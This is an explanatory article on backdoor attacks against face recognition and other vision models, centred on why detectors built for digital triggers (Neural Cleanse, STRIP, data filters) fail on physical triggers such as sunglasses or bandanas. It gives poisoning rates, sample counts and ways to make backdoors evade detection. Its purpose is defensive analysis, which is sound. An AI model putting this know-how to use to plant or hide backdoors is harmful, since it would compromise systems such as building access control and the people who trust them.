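# Why backdoor defenses designed for digital triggers fail on physical ones

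## What is a physical backdoor trigger, and where do defenses look for it?

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a model learns in training and shows only when a particular feature, the trigger, appears in its input. In an early demonstration, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a model that recognizes US traffic signs to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it had a small sticker on it. A yellow Post-it note was enough to cause the error, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 1%.

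Because that drop is small, the usual acceptance test misses a backdoor. A buyer measures a model's accuracy on pictures held back from training, and none of those pictures contains the trigger. Researchers have therefore built defenses that look for backdoors directly, most of them designed for triggers that an attacker edits into the image file. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) ran four of these defenses against models whose triggers were real objects, and all four performed poorly.

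### A pair of sunglasses as a trigger

Suppose a face recognition model controls the door of an office building. It learned the faces of the staff from labeled photographs, and it returns a name for each person at the door. An attacker who can add to the training set inserts photographs of various people wearing the same sunglasses, all labeled with the chief executive's name. These pictures are poisoned samples, and the chief executive's name is the target label.

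Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize its total error on *n* clean photographs labeled with the correct names and *m* poisoned photographs labeled with the target. The poisoned photographs show different faces but share the same sunglasses and label, so the easiest way for the model to reduce its error on them is to associate the sunglasses with the label. The clean photographs keep the model accurate on faces without those sunglasses. Anyone who later wears the sunglasses at the door may get the chief executive's access.

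The injection rate is the poisoned share of the training set, *m*/(*m* + *n*). The attack success rate is the share of previously unseen photographs containing the trigger that the model assigns the target label.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, tested a particular pair of glasses as a trigger on a data set of about 600,000 face images of 1,283 people. Using 57 poisoned images, roughly one in ten thousand, they achieved an attack success rate of around 90%. The model's accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning. Other glasses did not activate the backdoor.

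Wenger and colleagues used a far higher injection rate, 25%, on photographs of ten volunteers. With sunglasses as the trigger, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on two model architectures and 94% on a third. A clean model scored about 10% on the same measure, as expected when one person in ten is the target. The gap between the two injection rates is smaller than it looks once data set size is considered. Wenger and colleagues had only about 430 clean training photographs, so they reached 25% with about 140 poisoned ones.

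### Edited pixels and real objects

A digital trigger is a change to the image file, such as a small square in one corner. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) calls a trigger static if it has the same appearance and position in every training and test image. When an attacker pastes a static trigger over part of each picture, all the poisoned images have the same pixel values there, and each matches its clean original everywhere else. To use the trigger at run time, someone has to edit each image between the camera and the model, which *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) considers impractical for systems that process live video.

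A physical trigger is an object or marking in front of the camera. Besides sunglasses, *FIGhost* (2025) lists stickers, traffic cones and footballs as triggers researchers have used. The attacker does not have to edit the image file at run time. There is also no clean original, since a photograph of someone in sunglasses has no otherwise identical copy without them.

A real pair of sunglasses rarely produces the same pixels twice. Its size in the image depends on the wearer's distance from the camera, and its position in the frame varies. Turning the head changes its outline, and some of the photographs that Chen and colleagues took show little more than the side of the glasses. Hair or a hand may cover part of it, and its colors differ between daylight and office lighting. The training method in *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* (2021) simulates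 changes in angle, distance, rotation, brightness and noise. Soft triggers also bend. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) describes tests with a pattern on a T-shirt, where folds are unavoidable. In the experiments of *BadCLIP++* (2026), ordinary printers shifted the colors of stickers, roughened their edges and slightly altered their size. The camera then adds blur, compression and noise. Wenger and colleagues simulated these three effects and found that sunglasses still worked as a trigger, even at levels that lowered the model's accuracy on clean faces.

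Changes in a trigger's position and appearance are a problem for the attacker too. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) trained models to locate objects, using poisoned images with a small patch in the top left corner. When the patch was moved to 144 positions across the test images, the attack succeeded about 4% of the time on average. In the camera tests of *Detector Collapse* (2024), at 1 to 5 meters and angles from 15° to 165°, a trigger with a fixed pattern also lost much of its effect as distance and angle changed. To address this, *Detector Collapse* trained the model on the varied appearance of an everyday object, a basketball, and then used a real one as the trigger. A physical backdoor therefore has to respond to a range of appearances to work.

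The sunglasses still keep their shape and actual colors from one photograph to the next, and a worn pair sits over the eyes wherever the face is in the frame. When Wenger and colleagues placed the sunglasses off the face, the attack success rate fell from 99% to 81%. Zhao and colleagues replaced the fixed object with a spatial relation, a person holding an umbrella overhead, which different people and umbrellas can set off. This variation may or may not also be why the defenses fail.

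Many experiments use triggers that fall between digital and physical, such as a picture of real sunglasses pasted onto faces, scaled and placed to fit. Wenger and colleagues found that a model poisoned with these composites also responds, at similar rates, to people wearing real sunglasses, so pasting is a reasonable substitute for taking new photographs when planting a backdoor. It is a weaker way to test a defense because a pasted object lacks the shadows, the bending and most of the changes in viewpoint that a photograph would have.

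### Three places to look

A defender can examine the training data, the finished model, or each input as it arrives, depending on what they have access to. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore classifies defenses by whether the defender can access the data, the model's internals, or only the model's outputs.

Data filtering searches the training set for poisoned samples. It requires the whole set, with the poisoned samples still in it, and usually a model trained on that set. Simple checks on the data alone do badly. Chen and colleagues removed the 5% of training images furthest from the average image, but this caught none of their poisoned samples. Counting the images per label did not help either, because the counts were already uneven in the clean data. Later filters therefore compare the trained model's internal representations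 of the images. The detection rate for these methods is the share of poisoned samples flagged, and even a high rate may leave enough of them for the attack to work. If an attacker had planted 600 poisoned images in the data of Chen and colleagues, a filter that caught 90% of them would have left 60, and 57 were enough to create the backdoor.

Many organizations buy or download a model and never see its training data. For this reason, TrojAI, a multi-year program of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, concentrated on inspecting models after training, according to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026). ("Trojan" is another word for backdoor.) This inspection, called model scanning, requires the model's weights. One approach, trigger inversion, also needs some clean images, and uses optimization to search for a pattern that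 pushes those images toward one label. Another, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model on any images. It works best with a reference collection of models already known to be clean or backdoored.

In model scanning, the detection rate is the share of backdoored models flagged. Each model gives one yes-or-no result, so a precise rate requires many models. The TrojAI teams built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Wenger and colleagues had ten backdoored models per trigger object, one for each target label, so a single model changes their detection rate for an object by ten percentage points.

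The defender can test each photograph at the door before acting on the model's answer. An input-perturbation test alters the photograph, for example by blending it with other faces, and checks whether the answer is suspiciously stable or unstable. The defender needs the model's outputs and perhaps a few clean images for blending, but not the training data or weights. The detection rate is the share of triggered inputs that the test flags. Because the test runs during the attack, each missed trigger opens the door. The test also delays legitimate users.

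A detection rate of 40% can thus mean that a filter leaves 60% of the poisoned pictures in the training set, that a scanner misses 60% of the backdoored models, or that a run-time check lets through 60% of the intruders wearing sunglasses. Wenger and colleagues set the results of the four defenses they tested side by side, but the columns cannot be ranked against each other because one counts models, two count training images, and one counts run-time inputs.

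### False alarms and AUROC

A defense that flags everything has a perfect detection rate, so a detection rate is meaningless without the false positive rate, the share of clean models or images that the defense wrongly flags. Even a low false positive rate can cause many false alarms at run time. Wenger and colleagues set their run-time test to a false positive rate of 5%. At a door that checks 10,000 people a day, one of them an intruder, that setting would stop about 500 innocent people.

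Most defenses return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. For example, a scanner might score eight face recognition models for suspicion. The four backdoored models get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the four clean ones get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
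| 0.25 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate, and it summarizes detection across all thresholds. It equals the share of pairs, each with one backdoored and one clean model, in which the backdoored model scores higher. Here that happens in 13 of 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.81. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

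In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) tested a scanner on ten clean and ten backdoored face recognition models, using triggers such as sunglasses and hats that they pasted into the images. The scanner's AUROC was 0.817, but at their chosen threshold it flagged half the clean models. They also report a detection rate of 0.94, but a share of ten models must be a multiple of 0.1, so it is unclear what this rate measures. They suggest that the false alarms reflect weaknesses that training accidentally left in the clean models.

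Reese and colleagues describe false positives as a major difficulty throughout TrojAI, partly because a clean model that is simply bad at one class can look backdoored. The program first judged scanners by cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Teams responded by spending their time adjusting the probabilities their scanners returned, and the program switched to AUROC, which depends only on how a scanner ranks the models. But AUROC doesn't provide the threshold a buyer needs to accept or reject a single model.

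### Object detectors

The models discussed so far give one label to a whole picture. An object detector (not to be confused with a backdoor detector) finds things in a scene and returns a box, a class and a confidence between 0 and 1 for each, such as "person, 0.97". Many detectors first propose several overlapping boxes for the same object, then keep the most confident one and discard those that overlap it heavily, a step called non-maximum suppression. Liu and colleagues note that newer detectors in the DETR family skip this step and return the final boxes directly. A backdoor can cause more kinds of error in a detector than in a classifier. Reese and colleagues list triggers that delete a box, add a false one, move one or change its class, and the effect can be limited to one object or extend to every object of a class in the scene. The attack success rate for a detector is the share of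 triggered cases in which the intended error occurs, so a 90% rate can mean that people go undetected or that they are mislabeled, depending on the attack.

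## What happened when four standard defenses were tested on real objects?

Wenger and colleagues at the University of Chicago published tests of four defenses at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2021. They ran each defense's original code and were the first to evaluate any of the four on physical triggers.

### Ten volunteers and seven objects

No public data set showed the same object on many different faces, so the team made one. Ten volunteers posed indoors and outdoors for 3,205 phone photographs. They wore no trigger in 535 of these and one of seven objects in the other 2,670: colored dot stickers, sunglasses, a temporary face tattoo drawn in outline, a filled-in tattoo, white tape, a bandana or clip-on earrings.

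To build a backdoored model, the researchers put 80% of the clean photographs into a training set, then added photographs of one object, all labeled with the same volunteer's name, until these made up 25% of the set. They repeated this with each volunteer as the target label, which gave ten models per object for each network architecture. They used three architectures (VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet) already trained on large public collections of faces. In each, they replaced the last layer with one that classifies a photograph as one of the ten volunteers, and retrained only the last two layers.

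Six of the seven objects worked as triggers. On VGG16 and ResNet50, all six had attack success rates of 95% to 100%. On DenseNet, the rates were 94% to 98%, except for white tape, which reached 81%. The clean models were 99% to 100% accurate. Backdoored VGG16 models stayed at 98% or above, but some of the others fell to 90%, a drop that a careful buyer might notice.

Earrings worked as triggers only 58% to 85% of the time and lowered accuracy more. Face recognition models rely mainly on features near the middle of the face, and earrings hang at its edge. When the team used editing software to move the earring to the center of the face, its success rate rose to at least 98%. The team left earrings out of the defense tests.

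### Detection rates for six objects

The team considered seven published defenses and ruled out three. One had no public code, and another was available only as a program for models trained on a different data set. The third, fine-pruning, removes neurons that the model does not use for normal classification and requires a trusted set of clean images. An earlier draft of the study, *Backdoor Attacks on Facial Recognition in the Physical World* (2020), included fine-pruning and described its efficacy as limited.

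The four remaining defenses cover all three places a defender can look. Neural Cleanse scans the model using trigger inversion and raises an alarm if it finds an unusually small trigger. Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering filter the data, and STRIP tests inputs by blending them with other photographs.

The table gives the detection rates Wenger and colleagues reported. For every defense except Neural Cleanse, the rate is an average over the ten target labels, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

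| Trigger object | Activation Clustering (poisoned images flagged) | Spectral Signatures (poisoned images flagged) | Neural Cleanse (models flagged) | STRIP (triggered inputs flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 43 ± 26% | 44 ± 10% | 60% | 34 ± 14% |
| White tape | 41 ± 31% | 41 ± 8% | 30% | 39 ± 17% |
| Sunglasses | 47 ± 30% | 41 ± 7% | 10% | 41 ± 24% |
| Bandana | 42 ± 17% | 45 ± 9% | 0% | 39 ± 18% |
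| Tattoo, filled in | 48 ± 24% | 44 ± 7% | 0% | 21 ± 12% |
| Tattoo, outline | 54 ± 25% | 43 ± 6% | 0% | 11 ± 7% |

A defense that flags items at random flags bad and clean ones at the same rate, so a defense does better than chance only if its detection rate exceeds its false positive rate.

STRIP ran at a false positive rate of 5%, so its detection rates of 11% to 41% are about two to eight times what random flagging would achieve. The signal it detects is real but weak. At the office door, it would let through about nine in ten intruders with the outline tattoo.

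Activation Clustering did worse than chance, flagging clean photographs more often than poisoned ones. Its false positive rate, which the team reports only in their text, was 58% to 74%. If that rate applies to all the clean training photographs, deleting the flagged images would increase the poisoned share of the data. For sunglasses, the filter would remove about 67 of the roughly 143 poisoned photographs and at least 248 of the 428 clean ones, raising the poisoned share from 25% to about 30%.

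Spectral Signatures may have done little better than deleting images at random. It removes a fixed share of the images under each label, 1.5 times the share the defender estimates is poisoned. Wenger and colleagues do not give the estimate they used. If it was 25%, to match the injection rate, the filter removed 37.5% of the images under each label, and random deletion would have caught about 37.5% of the poisoned ones. Spectral Signatures caught 41% to 45%.

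The team then deleted the flagged images and retrained the model, as the method prescribes, but the attack success rate fell by less than 2%. This may be because the filter missed about 80 poisoned photographs, which made up at least around 16% of the remaining training set. In the team's earlier experiments, 15% to 25% was enough for a reliable backdoor.

Neural Cleanse flagged 10 of the 60 models, and six of those used dots as the trigger. It is unclear how many it would flag by chance, because the team reports no Neural Cleanse scores for their clean models. Each object's detection rate is also a rough estimate, because it comes from only ten models. A scanner that catches a quarter of bandana models on average would still miss all ten about 6% of the time. For dots, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. The ten models also share most of their training photographs,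 so they provide less evidence than ten independent models would.

### The same defenses on digital triggers

All four defenses had performed far better in the papers that introduced them. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) tested six models with digital backdoors. All six scored above 3 on its anomaly scale, where a score above 2 flags a model as backdoored, and the clean versions scored below 2.

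*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) used a data set of small photographs with 5,000 images for each of ten labels. The triggers were a single colored pixel or a small X or L shape, and either 250 or 500 poisoned images were added to the target label. The filter left at most seven poisoned images when 500 were added, and usually fewer than 25 when 250 were added. In the one exception, 57 remained, but that backdoor had worked on only 74% of triggered images before filtering. After retraining, the models misclassified triggered images about as often as a model trained only on clean data.

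Activation Clustering did just as well in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018). It sorted poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy on handwritten digits, where the trigger was a pattern of inverted pixels in one corner. It made no errors on traffic signs, where the trigger was a picture resembling a Post-it note. The note was still a digital trigger because the researchers pasted it into the image files.

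*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) missed fewer than 1% of triggered inputs overall with the false positive rate set at 1%. On small photographs and traffic signs, it had no false positives and missed no triggered inputs. Wenger and colleagues allowed a 5% false positive rate, which should have made detection easier.

| Defense | Digital triggers, original paper | Real objects, Wenger and colleagues | Chance level on real objects |
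|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 6 of 6 models | 10 of 60 models | Unknown |
| Spectral Signatures | 77% to 100% of poisoned images | 41% to 45% | 37.5%, if the estimate was 25% |
| Activation Clustering | Nearly 100% of poisoned images | 41% to 54% | 58% to 74% |
| STRIP | Over 99% of triggered inputs | 11% to 41% | 5% |

### Other differences between the tests

The drop is large for every defense, but the tests on real objects changed the pictures, the number of images, the training method and the share of poisoned data from the original papers, as well as the trigger. To separate the effects of these changes, someone would have to run the defenses on a digital trigger in the same photographs and models.

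Wenger and colleagues also trained their three architectures with a digital square as the trigger, which had an attack success rate of 91% to 100%, but they report no defense results for it. They state that Activation Clustering identifies digital triggers more easily than physical ones, but they did not measure this on their own models.

The missing control matters most for the two data filters. All the poisoned photographs go under one label, so at a 25% injection rate that label has about 143 poisoned photographs and about 43 clean ones of the target volunteer, making it 77% poisoned. Tran and colleagues assume that less than half of a label's images are poisoned, and they added only 5% or 10%. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tested labels with at most 33%, and two of their three methods for identifying the poisoned group of images depend on that group being smaller.

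A digital square at the same injection rate might therefore have got past both filters too. Lowering the rate a little would not have helped the filters, because with ten labels of equal size, poisoned images outnumber clean ones under the target label once the injection rate passes 9%.

The team also built a backdoor that would have been a fairer test of the defenses. They combined photographs of their ten volunteers with photographs of 65 public figures, poisoned only the volunteers' photographs, and chose a public figure as the target label. As triggers, sunglasses still succeeded 100% of the time and the bandana 98%, but dots fell to 85% and white tape to 68%. In another test with about 500 people, sunglasses and the bandana stayed above 95%. The team reports no defense results for any of these models.

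The high injection rate probably doesn't explain why STRIP failed. More poisoned photographs should strengthen the link between the object and the target label, and a stronger link should better survive the blending STRIP does. The injection rate is also unlikely to explain the failure of Neural Cleanse, which examines only the finished model.

Trigger size may explain some of Neural Cleanse's misses. Gao and colleagues had already described it as limited against large triggers, and the sunglasses and bandana are large. But it also missed the small tattoos. Neural Cleanse can also perform badly when configured wrongly, but that explanation is less likely because three of its creators, Yuanshun Yao, Haitao Zheng and Ben Zhao, also worked on the study of real objects.

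Starting from pretrained models may have affected the results too. Tran and colleagues suggest that a network amplifies the trigger in its internal representations as it learns, because the trigger is a very useful clue to the label. The whole network could do this in their experiments, but only the last two layers of the face recognition models could change.

Finally, the study comes from a single research group and covers ten faces, photographed with one model of phone, and one type of task. The team also tried a yellow smiley sticker on everyday items such as mugs and backpacks, and found that attack success and accuracy were both around 90%. This supports the claim that physical backdoors work on other kinds of images, but the team did not run the defenses on these models.

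### Similar objects set off the backdoor

The study also found that accessories other than the trigger can set off a physical backdoor, a weakness that none of the four defenses exploits. According to the study's supplementary materials, the team photographed the volunteers in 26 other accessories, including hats, headbands, scarves and masks. More than half of these set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, and hats and headbands were among those that did so most often. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the ten bandana models, but a company that tested its door camera on staff in winter hats would have seen many of them identified as the same colleague.

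Sunglasses were a more selective trigger. The 26 accessories set off that backdoor about 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever set it off. The team traced this to three volunteers who wore eyeglasses in their clean photographs. The model learned from those photographs that glasses alone do not indicate the target label. When the researchers removed those three people and retrained the model, all 15 pairs set off the backdoor every time.

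An attacker can use the same effect to hide a backdoor. When the team added correctly labeled photographs of the volunteers in five other bandanas, false activations fell sharply, although some remained.

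## Why does trigger inversion miss a worn or everyday object?

Neural Cleanse flagged none of the 30 models that Wenger and colleagues backdoored with a bandana or a tattoo. It searches for a backdoor by trying to reconstruct the trigger from the trained model, and it assumes the trigger has a particular form. Most later trigger inversion methods build on the same search and share at least some of its assumptions.

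### Searching for the smallest trigger

Wang and colleagues treat a backdoor as a shortcut to the target class. To make a clean face recognition model identify every employee as the chief executive, someone would have to paste much of the chief executive's face over each photograph, whereas adding the trigger is enough in a backdoored model. The smallest change that makes the model assign every picture to one class should therefore be much smaller for the target class than for the others.

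The search takes one class at a time, as if that class were the target label, and looks for two grids the size of the image. The pattern *P* holds a color for each pixel, and the mask *M* holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Together they turn a clean image *x* into

*x′* = (1 − *M*) · *x* + *M* · *P*

The mask sets how much the pattern replaces each original pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and values in between blend the two. The same mask and pattern apply to every image.

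An optimizer then adjusts *M* and *P* to minimize, over all the clean images,

loss(*f*(*x′*), *t*) + λ · |*M*|

Here *f*(*x′*) is the model's output for the altered image and *t* is the class under test. The loss is large when the model gives some other answer. |*M*| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels the pattern covers. The weight λ balances the loss against the size of the mask. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the model classifies more than 99% of the altered images as *t* with as small a mask as possible. On a model that recognizes 1,283 people, the search took 14.6 seconds per class on average, or 5.2 hours for all classes.

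### Deciding which mask is abnormally small

Each search yields one number, the size of the mask. The method compares these sizes across classes with an anomaly index:

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

The median absolute deviation is the median of the classes' distances from the median mask size, so it measures how far a typical class lies from that median. A single odd class barely changes it but could greatly inflate a standard deviation. The factor 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags a class as a backdoor target if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

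Suppose nine classes of a ten-class model have masks of sizes 92, 95, 97, 99, 100, 101, 103, 105 and 108. The table shows the result for two possible sizes of the tenth mask.

| Size of the tenth mask | Median of all ten | Median absolute deviation | Distance from median | Anomaly index | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99.5 | 4.0 | 69.5 | 11.7 | Flagged |
| 90 | 99.5 | 4.0 | 9.5 | 1.6 | Passes |

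The class with a mask size of 90 still has the smallest mask of the ten, and it may well be a backdoor target. But mask sizes vary enough among the clean classes that 90 isn't an outlier. In this example, the mask would have to be smaller than about 87.6 to be flagged.

Wang and colleagues publish sample output with their code from a backdoored traffic-sign model with 43 classes. The median mask covers 64.5 pixels, with a scaled deviation of 13.2. One class has a mask of 16.1 pixels, which gives it an index of 3.65. The trigger was a white square of 16 pixels on 32 × 32 images, so the search recovered a pattern of almost the same size.

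Trigger inversion sometimes finds a pattern that differs from the attacker's trigger. In a face recognition model with a trigger of 3,481 pixels, the search found a pattern of 311 pixels in a different part of the image that set off the same backdoor. The index therefore depends on the smallest pattern that works, which may be far smaller than the object or patch used in training.

The method can also be fragile on the digital patches it was designed for. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested it on models with an ordinary patch backdoor after reducing the precision of their weights, as companies often do to make models cheaper to run. At 8 bits per weight, the method detected nothing, although the attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time. At 4 bits, the method worked on traffic signs but failed on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

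### How well a bandana or sunglasses fit the search

The formula for *x′* describes a trigger with one fixed pattern, in one fixed place, pasted over the image. The penalty on the mask and the comparison between classes add the assumption that the trigger is small. A worn object violates all four assumptions to some degree. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes Neural Cleanse as a search for the smallest adversarial patch, meaning a patch that fools a model whatever else is in the picture. The paper's conclusion that Neural Cleanse by construction cannot detect physical backdoors is too strong, because the method flagged six of the ten models with dot stickers.

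Trigger inversion searches for a single picture of the trigger, but a pair of sunglasses has different pixels in every photograph. A single picture may still activate the backdoor. Wenger and colleagues found that models poisoned with pasted images of sunglasses also respond to real ones, but they did not report whether models poisoned with real sunglasses respond to a flat picture of them.

The mask also covers the same pixels in every image, whereas sunglasses follow the eyes. A mask that covers the eyes in one photograph may cover the forehead in another. To make the model misclassify more than 99% of the photographs, the search might have to enlarge the mask until it covers the eyes in nearly all of them, and the mask would then resemble one for a clean class. This problem was probably moderate in the experiments of Wenger and colleagues, because most of their pictures are straight-on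 headshots. They also shifted the training images by up to 10% and rotated them by up to 30°, which should teach a model to recognize the object in slightly different places.

Size is probably a bigger difficulty. When Wang and colleagues enlarged a white square on their traffic-sign images, they could no longer detect it beyond 14 × 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. They could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image in a face model with 1,283 classes, but only up to 18% in a handwritten-digit model with ten. They explain that a model with more classes needs larger changes to push every image into a clean class, so a backdoor's mask stands out more. The models of Wenger and colleagues had only ten classes, which suggests a limit nearer 18% than 39%. Wenger and colleagues do not report how much of each photograph the bandana covers, but it is one of the two larger objects they tested.

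The assumption that the trigger covers the image like a pasted picture fits a bandana fairly well, because cloth is opaque. Sunglasses are harder to imitate because their lenses reflect the surroundings, and one fixed pattern cannot reproduce reflections that change. The lenses may also let part of the eyes show through, but a mask value between 0 and 1 can reproduce that.

Wenger and colleagues do not publish the masks that the search found for their models, so we can only infer which assumption contributed most to its failure.

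Two digital attacks show that a trigger can evade Neural Cleanse without being a physical object. The trigger in *Checkerboard* (2026) is a faint pattern spread over the whole image, and its anomaly index was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 1.12 on a 100-class set of larger photographs, both below the detection threshold of 2. The paper attributes this to the mask penalty, which steers the search toward small, concentrated patterns. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025), the trigger is a natural image feature at an unusual strength, and the scores also stayed below 2. Covering a large area can therefore be enough for a trigger to defeat the method, even if the trigger doesn't change between images.

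*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022), by some of the same researchers as the face study, tested objects already in the photographs as triggers. The team searched two large public image collections for objects that appear alongside many different things, such as jeans, chairs, wheels, doormats and chain-link fences. They gave photographs containing one of these objects a target label, at an injection rate of 20%. Neural Cleanse flagged the correct target label in 16% of the models.

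These backdoors were weaker than those in the face study. In one of the two collections, the trigger object caused the intended error 68% of the time on average, and accuracy on clean images fell from 79% to 72%. A search that requires a 99% success rate may have trouble finding a backdoor that often fails even when the real object is present. The low detection rate supports the finding on faces, but it does not show that the object's physical appearance is the reason.

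### Why dots were easier to find

Size alone cannot explain which models Neural Cleanse caught, because it missed every model with a tattoo, and the tattoos are small too.

Some of the differences between objects could be chance. If dots and tape were equally easy to detect, a gap as large as six detections in ten models against three in ten would arise more than a third of the time. For dots and either tattoo, a gap of six against none would arise by chance only about one time in 90. The difference between dots and tattoos is probably real, though these figures assume that the ten models for each object are independent, which is not quite true.

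Nine of the ten detections involved dots or tape, the plainest of the six objects. A dot sticker resembles the patches that Wang and colleagues used. It is flat and has a uniform color that faces lack, and it stays a round spot when it shifts or turns a little. A small blob of that color may be enough to imitate it. A tattoo has more detailed lines, and a small movement puts them on different pixels.

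Detail alone does not defeat trigger inversion. Wang and colleagues detected triangles, checkerboards, and squares of randomly colored pixels. However, those patterns were identical in every image, so the search could copy them exactly. A combination of detail and movement would explain the tattoo results, but Wenger and colleagues did not test this.

Some of the ten detections may also be false alarms. If the mask sizes of clean classes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them would fall far enough below the median to be flagged. A clean model with ten classes would then raise an alarm about one time in five. The true rate is probably lower, because Neural Cleanse flagged none of the 30 models with bandanas or tattoos. Still, the single detection for sunglasses could easily be a false alarm, and Wenger and colleagues do not say whether the flagged class was the target label.

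### Fixing the size of the patch

One fix is to stop searching for the smallest mask. In *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2019) designed a method to detect triggers that look natural in a scene, such as a rainbow in the sky or a tennis ball next to a dog. They fix a square patch in one corner of the image and search only for the colors inside it. For each pair of source and target classes, they measure the share of source images that the best patch makes the model classify as the target. They repeat this for patch widths from 8% to 22% of the image's width and average the results. If the highest average over all pairs exceeds a threshold, they call the model backdoored.

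The method depends on the trigger having appeared in different places during training, so the varying position of physical objects, otherwise a difficulty, helps the defender. When Xiang and colleagues trained a model with a butterfly pasted at varied positions, the attack succeeded 98% of the time at random positions in new images. When they always pasted the butterfly in the bottom left corner, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time there, 14.4% one pixel to the right and 4.1% at random positions. If the trigger's position varied in training, the defender can search for it in any corner.

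A patch smaller than the object can also be enough, because the model often responds to part of a trigger. This worked less well for sunglasses than for most other objects. Keeping only the central 64% of the sunglasses reduced the attack success rate from 93% to 40%.

The search nevertheless separated all nine backdoored models from their clean versions at any threshold between 0.6 and 0.8. One was a face recognition model with 33 public figures that identified Barack Obama as Cristiano Ronaldo when he wore sunglasses. The patch was in the top left corner, away from the eyes, but still exposed the backdoor. Neural Cleanse detected two of the nine, even with settings the team tuned in its favor.

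That comparison was still unfair to Neural Cleanse. Each trigger changed the label of only one source class, while Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that works on every class. Xiang and colleagues did not expect it to succeed. They also ran three attacks on all classes and detected those, but did not report Neural Cleanse's results on them.

The researchers pasted digital images of the objects into the pictures at plausible positions chosen by hand, using the same pixels each time. The sunglasses were the only worn object. The result shows that inversion can still work when a trigger's position varies, but it provides no evidence about varied lighting, angle or shape.

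Searching every pair of classes also takes a lot of computation. A model that recognizes ten employees has 90 pairs, but one that recognizes 1,283 people has about 1.6 million. At the 14.6 seconds per search that Wang and colleagues reported, searching them all would take around 278 days on one processor, and Xiang and colleagues search several patch widths for each pair.

### When the trigger isn't a patch

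A trigger can alter the whole image instead of covering part of it. Some attacks apply a photo filter, and one called WaNet slightly warps the picture. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a scanner assumes the wrong form of trigger. For each kind of trigger, the test mixed 20 backdoored models with 20 clean ones, so guessing would be right about half the time.

The table gives the share of models that each scanner classified correctly. ABS, another inversion method, first identifies neurons that a backdoor seems to have taken over. It has one setting for patches and another for filters.

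| Scanner | Patch, any class | Patch, one class only | Nashville filter | Toaster filter | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| ABS, patch setting | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| ABS, filter setting | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| BEAGLE | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Neural Cleanse performed well on ordinary patches but close to chance on almost everything else. ABS's filter setting worked on the Nashville filter, which changes colors in a simple way, but not on the more complicated Toaster filter. The usual remedy is to run a scanner with one setting for each known kind of trigger, but Cheng and colleagues point out that this requires knowing the form of the attack in advance. Competitors in the TrojAI program had that information because the organizers published the trigger types and size ranges before each round,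 but a company that buys a face recognition model does not have it.

The pattern that Neural Cleanse found for a model backdoored with WaNet was so large that it resembled the natural features of the target class. A pattern that large isn't evidence of a backdoor, because pasting a whole cat onto any picture will probably make a clean model answer "cat". Worn objects may cause the same problem. If the smallest flat pattern that imitates a bandana is about as large as the part of a face needed to identify a person, a scanner that judges by size cannot tell the two apart.

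Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, tried to remove the assumption about form by searching for it as well. They replace the pasting formula with

*x′* = φ⁻¹((1 − *M*) · φ(*x*) + *M* · *P*)

The function φ converts an image from pixels into some other representation, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the same as in Neural Cleanse. A photo filter that affects every pixel can be a small, fixed change in another representation, which the mask and pattern can describe. The search trains two neural networks, one to act as φ and the other as φ⁻¹.

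A search this flexible could find a transformation that fools any model, so UNICORN adds constraints. An image passed through both networks without the trigger must come out almost unchanged. The mask must be small in the new representation, and the altered image must look similar to the original. Finally, the trigger's effect must be separable from the rest of the picture. To check this, the method combines part of the model's internal response to a triggered image, by default 10%, with the other 90% from an unrelated clean image, and the model must still output the target label.

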